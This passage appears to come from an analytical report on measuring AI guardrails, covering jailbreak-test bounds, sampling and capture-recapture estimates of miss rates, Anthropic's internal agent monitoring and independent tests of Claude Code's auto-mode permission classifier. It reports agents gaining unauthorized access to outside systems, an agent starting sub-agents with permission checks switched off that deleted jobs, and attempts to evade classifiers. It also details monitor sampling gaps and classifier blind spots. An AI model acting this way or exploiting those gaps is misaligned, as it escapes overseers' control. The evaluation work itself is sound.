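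The floor also applies only to FAR.AI's method, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in the older GPT-5.5 either. Yet The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That chatbot was probably running GPT-5.5. If so, the two results don't conflict, because AISI's experts could use the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI's method leaves out. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness between the two tests.

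Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacking the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This means testers like these would probably need at least 580 hours, on average, to find one. At a rate of one per 580 hours, a hundred attackers with the same skills who each spent 80 hours would find about 14. The test can't rule out that many, although the true number could be zero.

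A developer has to make assumptions about who the attackers are to get from such a limit to a claim about risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through these assumptions for a hypothetical company worried about novices with less than $30,000. The test questions have to represent what those novices would ask, and the safeguards in the test can't be stronger than the ones in use. The testers have to be more skilled than the novices on average, with comparable resources and good incentives.

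Clymer and colleagues' method estimates how many novices would give up before getting enough help to cause harm, rather than producing a pass or a fail. For each tester, the company plots the number of harmful requests answered against the hours spent. It then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate test measures. The method counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, so a guardrail failure that takes an expert 30 hours to find isn't reassuring by itself. Whether it matters depends on how much longer a novice would need, which a bounty program for skilled testers doesn't measure.

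### The UK principles

AISI published general guidance on such tests in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which attackers they have to stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
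4. Plan regular reassessment, because new attacks can make a sufficient safeguard insufficient.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim in step one, and ideally share the reasoning with outsiders.

Step one matters most for interpreting a null result. "No universal jailbreak found" can support a claim about novices but be nearly irrelevant to a claim about well-funded experts. The principles don't set a pass mark, such as a minimum number of expert hours. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presented Clymer and colleagues' safety case as one way to connect test results to a decision, but the company still has to choose its own limit on risk.

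AISI said in 2025 that it expected to update the principles, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no revised version. The closest additions cover broader topics. In July, AISI (2026) reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI. In October, AISI published its views on technical practice at AI companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, concludes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that, for each major way they offer a model, companies separately report both false positives on benign prompts and how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards.

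Fable 5 shows why guardrails need retesting after product changes as well as after new attacks. On June 12, 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with added safeguards, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later, so the leaderboard result doesn't apply to the version launched in June. The biology classifiers were revised in August, so only a new adversarial test could show how hard they are to get past now.

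## What live traffic shows and what it hides

Reading the items that a live guardrail flags measures its precision but not its detection rate, because a missed violation looks like any other passed item in the log.

Guardrail B from the earlier example detects 60% of violations and flags 0.05% of benign items. Suppose it handles ten million items in a month, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are violations. B raises about 5,600 flags. Reviewers read all the flagged items, find 600 violations and report a precision of 11%. The other 400 violations are among the 9.99 million unflagged items.

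Even the precision figure depends on how accurately reviewers judge the flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Precision calculated from those verdicts would have been too low.

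A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items is too small to show how many violations the guardrail misses. Reviewers would find 0.4 violations in it on average, and only about one even if the guardrail caught nothing. If they find none, then by the rule of three there could still be about 3,000 misses in the month, so the detection rate could be as low as 17%. Reading the sample would take 167 hours at a minute per item.

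To find ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 250,000 items, roughly two years' work for one person. Ten misses would put the detection rate somewhere between 45% and 76%. Random sampling requires no assumptions about where the misses are, which is a big advantage over the less laborious methods.

### Sampling more heavily at high scores

If the guardrail produces scores, most misses are probably not far below the threshold. Reviewers can read a larger share of the items there and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If they read one item in ten from some group, each violation they find in it counts as ten.

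Here is one way to spend the same 10,000 readings. The third column shows the true number of misses, which the operator wouldn't know.

| Score | Unflagged items | Misses | Items read | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 25 | 10 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Low | 9,774,400 | 50 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 2,444 |

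A typical result would be 25, two and zero finds, which gives estimates of 350 misses and a 63% detection rate, close to the true 60%.

The estimate is only this good if few violations have low scores, and the sample can't confirm that. Reading 4,000 low-scoring items without finding a violation is still consistent with up to about 7,300 misses in that group. There is a 2% chance of finding a single violation there, which would raise the estimate to about 2,800 misses and lower the estimated detection rate to 18%. Violations that the guardrail systematically fails to recognize, such as requests in a language it handles badly, would be in this group. If nearly all of a guard's scores are zero or one, like those of the reasoning guard Na tested, there is no useful middle group, so the scores have to come from another model.

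Anthropic combined both kinds of sampling in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated behaviour tests. They picked a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They reported not seeing "many important false negatives". A reader can't turn that into a rate without the number of transcripts and the number of false negatives.

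### A second detector

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two detectors. If they make independent errors, the share of the second detector's violations that the guardrail also caught is an estimate of the guardrail's detection rate. The estimated total is

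violations = (found by the first) × (found by the second) / (found by both)

Suppose reviewers confirm 600 violations among the guardrail's flags and 400 among a second detector's, with 240 on both lists. The guardrail caught 240 of the second detector's 400, or 60%, so the estimated total is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 violations. Reviewers only have to read items that at least one detector flagged.

Independence is a strong assumption, because obvious violations are easy for every detector to catch. Suppose half of the 1,000 violations are blatant and half are disguised. The guardrail catches 96% of the blatant ones and 24% of the disguised ones, again 600 in total. The second detector catches 68% and 12%, again 400. Even if their errors are independent within each half, about 341 violations will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 704 violations and a detection rate of 85%, when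 the true figures are 1,000 and 60%.

This kind of overlap is likely in practice. All seven monitors in Karne's test were better at catching requests that the model would have refused anyway. A second source that works differently, such as investigations of suspicious accounts, should share fewer blind spots than another text classifier. User reports are a poor second source for checking a filter, since nobody reports an answer that the filter blocked. The two lists would hardly overlap, and the formula would greatly overestimate the number of violations.

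Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches that look like a capture and a recapture. In July, an AI-run search of about 141,000 evaluation transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. That search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A broader scan then covered 481 million transcripts, and its first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

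The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, the number already found, but this estimate is unreliable because the fourth incident wasn't in the first search's pool, and by the second search the staff knew what such incidents looked like. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, so they aren't a random sample of incidents. Even if they were, finding four out of four would be compatible with a detection rate as low as about 47%. The broad scan is decent evidence that there are no more incidents of the same kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

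### Planted violations

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A guardrail's operator can do the same with known violations. If the operator plants 200 in a month's traffic and the guardrail flags 130, the estimated detection rate is 65%. If 600 real violations are confirmed among its other flags, the estimated total of real violations in the traffic is 600 / 0.65, or about 920. Because only 200 violations were planted, that estimate has a range of roughly 840 to 1,030.

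This assumes that planted violations are as hard to catch as real ones, and that anyone who reviews the flags can't tell which violations were planted.

Anthropic ran a very small test of this kind on the pipeline that monitors its own agents. One stage flags transcripts, and a second discards 95% of the flagged transcripts and summarizes the most concerning remaining ones for researchers. Staff planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With so few transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring the effect on detection, so the result may not apply to later versions.

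Real incidents exposed a gap that the five planted ones didn't. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second didn't surface either, probably because its filters favour the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Planted violations are also the best check that a guardrail is running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post on the company's report of that name, adds that the same setting also turned off the logging of the filters' flags. In a log, a filter that is off is hard to distinguish from one that has nothing to flag. One planted violation a day would have revealed the problem on the first day.

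Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it still had. Excluding the company's own red-teaming, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. That is reassuring to the extent that the classifier would have flagged such misuse, but the flagged transcripts can't show whether it missed any.

### Correcting a flag rate

An operator who knows a guardrail's error rates can work backwards from the flag rate to the base rate. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier notation, the flag rate q is b × d + (1 − b) × f, and solving for the base rate gives

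b = (q − f) / (d − f)

If a guardrail with 81% detection and a 1% false-positive rate flags 3% of items, the base rate is (3% − 1%) / (81% − 1%) = 2.5%. This assumes that both rates, usually measured on a benchmark, also hold in live traffic.

For rare violations, small errors in f ruin the estimate. Guardrail B flags 0.056% of items in the example, and with the right error rates the formula gives the correct base rate of 1 in 10,000. This is what happens if the operator has the false-positive rate slightly wrong:

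| False-positive rate the operator assumes | Estimated violations per 10,000 items |
|---|---|
| 0.045% | 1.8 |
| 0.050% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.055% | 0.2 |
| 0.060% | below zero |

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 reliably labeled benign items, and an operator that could label that many would have little need for the correction.

The formula is more useful for setting an upper limit on the base rate. The estimate is highest when f is zero, so the base rate can't exceed q / d. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1.2% of internal traffic and caught 72% of synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning. If that detection rate holds for real cases, at most 1.7% of the monitored traffic contained misaligned reasoning. The true figure could easily be near zero, because nearly all the flags may be false.

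A change in the flag rate can also come from the monitor. When Anthropic let another of its monitors reason before giving a verdict, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two figures come from different periods, but the change to the monitor is a much more likely explanation than a tripling of misbehaviour.

### Measured base rates

Published base rates for real traffic are scarce, and they need careful reading. Chu and colleagues describe the 7.18% violation rate in the data behind TWGuard as a natural distribution, but only 48 of the 1,302 violations came from people using an AI assistant. A language model wrote 633, and the other 621 came from posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board.

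Those 48 violations give a better idea of real use. Chu and colleagues started with 21,012 different prompts to the assistant, used two automated tools to select 930 suspicious ones, and had people label those. The 48 violations are 0.23% of all the prompts, but the true rate could be higher because nobody labelled the other 20,082. Even if people had read 300 of those at random and found no violations, the base rate could still have been as high as 1.2%.

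In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures use different units and definitions, so their ratio isn't meaningful. Although these conversations aren't violations in the usual sense, the precision of a guardrail that routes them to a safer response depends on the base rate in the same way. If 0.05% of messages contain such indicators, a detector that caught 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 4%. OpenAI warned that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

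### Monitoring a developer's own agents

All these methods assume that the guardrail received the item. Anthropic's monitors of its internal AI use checked only a sample of some traffic. The blog lists the sampling rates from the August report. The last column gives the chance that the monitor would check at least one of 20 harmful exchanges if it samples them independently.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 20 |
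|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 64% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 4% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.4% |

According to the blog, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a monitor with perfect detection would probably have missed an incident of 20 exchanges.

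Some agents were not monitored at all. The blog describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, and although Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, there is no record to check. At the end of August, the company said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

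Evaluations were another gap, since Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts after the fact. The fourth incident in the evaluation transcripts happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Congress member Greg Casar had asked whether the company could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

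Anthropic argues in its April update that gaps in coverage matter less than they seem to, because a misaligned model that tried something harmful once would probably try again. In support, it says that even a model whose rate of attempts maximizes the chance of exactly one would more likely than not make either none or at least two. With many independent opportunities, the chances at that rate are about 37% for no attempt, 37% for one and 26% for more. But 58% of the cases with any attempt have only one, so the calculation doesn't support the argument at that rate, though Anthropic is probably right that a model would struggle to match the rate precisely. Repeated attempts also do little to make detection more likely in traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2%.

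In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

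This doubt matters because a clean result is weak evidence of low risk if monitoring would usually look clean even when the risk was high. Suppose monitoring would look clean 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then multiplies the odds of low risk by only about 1.2. If monitoring would look clean just 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would multiply those odds by 9.5.

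Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review is an informed reading of Anthropic's evidence and didn't include a new test of the monitors.

### When nobody may read the traffic

Most of the methods above need people to read some live traffic, but many business customers have contracts that forbid this, and some services don't store any traffic.

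*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, proposes a partial substitute for having people read live inputs. A second model, trained on labelled public data, reads the inputs and estimates whether each of the guardrail's decisions is correct. The researchers evaluated it on 13 datasets using leave-one-dataset-out testing, as Fomin did.

| Guardrail | Share of its decisions that were correct | Share of the second model's verdicts that were correct |
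|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% |

The first column of figures is also the score for trusting every decision, so the second model adds information. The results are from the best version for each guardrail, which used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. They are averages over the datasets, and on some datasets the second model did no better than trusting every decision.

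Faulkner and colleagues advise against averaging the second model's probabilities and reporting the result as the guardrail's accuracy in live use. Among the versions that output probabilities, even the best-calibrated one was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so an operator could report an accuracy of 90% when the real figure was 70%.

Ranking the decisions by how trustworthy the second model rated them worked better. Overall, 33–44% of decisions were wrong. By accepting only those rated most trustworthy, the researchers could keep 24–36% of decisions, depending on the guardrail, with at most 10% of the accepted ones wrong. The remaining decisions could go to a stronger automated check. But the researchers needed labels to find the cutoff for a 10% error rate, and an operator has no labels for traffic that nobody may read.

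The test data also contain far more errors than ordinary traffic would. For Granite Guardian, the best version flagged 72% of wrong decisions, and the published averages suggest that it also flagged roughly a tenth of the correct ones. If only 1 live decision in 1,000 were wrong, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged decisions would actually be wrong. Sending the flagged decisions to another model might still be worthwhile, but human reviewers would waste most of their time on correct decisions.

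Some customers don't let even a model read their text. For them, Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing each input with a noisy string of ones and zeros meant to hide its content. At the same 10% error limit, this version could accept 14% of one guardrail's decisions and under 2% of the others'.

Deleting data also prevents later searches. According to the blog, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks look harmless in any single request. The company says it caught several attacks from compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time. Thirty days is enough for that, but too short for a discovery like the one Anthropic made in its own evaluation transcripts, where a search found an incident seven months after it happened.

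### After the block

A filter also changes the traffic an operator is trying to measure. When it blocks their requests, some people give up, some rephrase, and some move to another service, as the engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 did. If flags fall by half in the following month, misuse may have fallen, or people may have learned which wording passes. Shadow deployment avoids this reaction because users never notice the guardrail, but that also means it can't show what they will do once blocking starts.

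Retries also make the count of successful blocks misleading. Suppose 1,000 people each send one violating request and the filter blocks 600. If 300 of the people blocked rephrase once and get through, the log of flags still shows 600 successful blocks, although 700 of the 1,000 people got what they wanted. The filter caught 46% of the 1,300 violating requests but stopped only 30% of the people.

Reviewers can find violations the guardrail missed with less reading if they check what users send in the hour after a block, because violations are much more common there than in a random sample. This won't catch people who open a new account before trying again.

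AI models can adapt too, if training rewards them for avoiding a monitor. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments in August to catch attempts to break out of those environments, it modified the design so that training wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade the classifier. Without that precaution, the number of flags could fall during training while the behaviour continued in a form the classifier didn't recognize.

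## How different tests of one permission classifier disagree

Anthropic and outside researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode in seven ways during 2026 and published miss rates ranging from under 6% to 81%. These rates could all be right, because the tests differ in which actions they include, what they count as a violation and how much of the system they cover.

### Which actions reach the classifier

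Without auto mode, Claude Code's default was to ask the user to approve every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. In auto mode a second language model decides instead, but only for some actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and other actions that can't change anything | Runs unchecked |
| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs unchecked |
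| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting other agents, changing files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

Users can add rules that let particular commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Anthropic leaves project edits unchecked because users can review them with version control, and because checking each one would slow routine coding.

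The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the outputs because they may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. This leaves the classifier without some of the facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier doesn't receive the list, so it can't check whose job it is.

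Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: the agent may overstep what the user authorized, misjudge what a command will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overstepping and misjudgment, and most of the tests cover only one or two of the four reasons.

### Anthropic's figures from March

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March comes from 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the 6.6% reported for the first stage, so these figures may be averages over several runs.)

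The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss more often. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to choose what text the classifier receives, so the miss rate on new actions could be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made its overall performance worse.

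The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside the company, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3% if the attempts are independent. Sending secrets to an unknown server is wrong in almost any task, so the classifier rarely has to work out what the user authorized. That may be why it did better here, even though many of the attempts were disguised.

The false-positive rate of 0.4% means that about 40 of the 10,000 calls were blocked. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked that all 40 were harmless. If 1 call in 1,000 was a violation, about eight of the blocks were correct and the true false-positive rate is nearer 0.3%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the classifier blocked 0.8% of the benign actions it checked.

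The base rate matters more than either of these. In the earlier example, with 1 violation in 1,000 actions, precision was about 17%. With 1 in 10,000, it would be about 2%, so the classifier would block about 48 harmless actions for every violation it stopped.

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Claude Opus 5 gives one hint about which is closer. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But the base rate for auto mode could be well above 1 in 10,000, because a completion is not the same as an action and the count leaves out ordinary overstepping, such as deleting too many branches.

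A count of blocks doesn't show whether the classifier works either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a denial in about 10% of sessions if the classifier checked about 26 actions per session.

### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

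The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each simulated system also contained similar items the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another person's job with nearly the same name. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined what the user had authorized.

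The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unauthorized.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

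Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorized actions and 19.8% of the authorized ones, so over the whole test its blocks did not indicate whether the user had authorized an action. Its precision was still 55%, because 56% of the actions were violations. On Anthropic's March figures, a block is about 200 times as likely for a violation as for a benign action, yet precision could be only 2% if violations are rare enough. Comparing the two tests by precision would therefore wrongly suggest that auto mode was better at distinguishing violations in the first.

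The overall rates also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Unauthorized actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Removing stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |

When the task was to cancel jobs, auto mode did block unauthorized actions more often than authorized ones (47% versus 11%). More than half of all unauthorized actions came from the stored-file tasks, and without those tasks the overall miss rate would be 64%. Some of the false positives for services are repeats, because the agent retried the services one at a time after a block, and each new denial counted as another false positive.

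Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent on the same requests with all permission checks off. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 in auto mode. With one run per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

### Where the gap comes from

Ji and colleagues warn that their 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their rate includes file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. These made up 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%. But leaving them out lowers the miss rate only to 70%, so they account for roughly 11 of the 64 points between the two studies.

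The boundary matters more in some projects than in others. In the simulated systems, the lists of jobs and stored files were themselves files in the project folder, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. In an ordinary code project, an edit mostly changes text that the user can restore. The 81% is therefore more relevant to teams that keep live configuration in the project folder.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions arose by accident in everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side. Telling those items apart often requires facts that appear only in tool output, such as who owns a job, and the classifier never receives tool output.

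The tests also define violations differently. Anthropic's violations are actions that struck somebody as wrong, so they probably tend to be more harmful. Ji and colleagues count any action that touches an item outside the authorized set, however little damage it does. Their classifier data give weak support to this explanation for the disagreement, since auto mode missed 94% of unauthorized actions when the request named one item and 78% when it covered a wide range. The support is weak because the two confidence intervals overlap (83–100% and 66–89%), contrary to what the paper reports, and because the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

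Labelling mistakes can't explain much of the 81% miss rate. A Claude model labelled the actions, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the labels. At that rate, the human would disagree with about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if all 30 were actions that the classifier allowed and the model wrongly labelled as unauthorized, the miss rate would still be 76%.

### What auto mode replaces

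Whether a 17% miss rate is good or bad depends on how people would otherwise check the actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

Most users are probably somewhere in between. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% in August, and took this as a sign that many click through without reading. But careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate, as with doctors who override drug alerts. The rate may have risen because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, rather than because users became more careless.

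Anthropic has a somewhat better comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do object when they read something closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. For many users, the alternative to auto mode is running at least some commands without review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

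### People against the classifier

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode's decisions with those of 1,053 paid testers on the same commands. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

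| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers caught six, or 5%. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least for commands like these, a second check by people who approve by habit adds almost no protection.

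The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and a bad approval couldn't hurt them. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so some may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Developers with a real project at stake probably catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that to match the classifier. The finding that the classifier catches more than developers do is therefore much more certain than the size of the gap.

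Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on rare targets and repeated alarms would predict this drop. Part of it could also come from comparing different people, because testers who reach a fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

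Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. But Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, warns that auto mode can lose a limit the user set in conversation, such as "don't push", if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. The study couldn't have detected this problem because the planted commands were dangerous with or without such a limit.

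The 89% is also less precise than it looks. There were 1,053 different testers, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only twenty, the effective sample size for the classifier would be closer to twenty than to a thousand.

The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. If the testers rejected harmless prompts as often as Claude Code's users reject prompts in general (3%), a rejection would multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by about 4.5. With the March false-positive rate, a block by auto mode would multiply those odds by about 220. The gap between 4.5 and 220 is only approximate because the rates come from different groups of people and different versions of the classifier.

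### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, but the gap appeared at every severity level.

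The difference between the modes may depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those are seriously harmful. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, only 2.4% are, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, which could easily lead the pipeline to flag more harmless sessions.

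The users weren't randomly assigned to a mode either. Auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have done different work from people who didn't. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. A more convincing comparison would count serious incidents among all sessions, for similar users and tasks.

### Attacks by outside testers

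Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The classifier's miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Better evidence comes from a separate set that Apollo kept to itself. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new one misses about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic doesn't report whether false positives also rose. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because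 Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but lists problems that monitor developers still have to solve, including what it means for a user to authorize an action and how much information a monitor should receive. Anthropic found these two difficulties in its own misses, and Ji and colleagues built them into their tasks.

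Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in web pages and other content could hijack the agent. Anthropic commissioned the test but didn't see the 72 scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model worked. By the rule of three, the true success rate for each model could still be up to 0.4% if the attempts are independent. But ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%.

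Although the result is good evidence about the models, it is poor evidence about auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol makes the difference clear. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 137 of 720 attacks worked with full access and 42 worked with Codex's automatic reviewer. The reviewer apparently prevented about 95 successful attacks. The Claude models had the better outcome, but the OpenAI reviewer had the larger marginal value in this test. (OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.)

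When the results came out, the software developer Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, because the 4% limit applies to scenarios like the 72 in the test, and an attacker can look for a different one.

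### Harm that the command doesn't show

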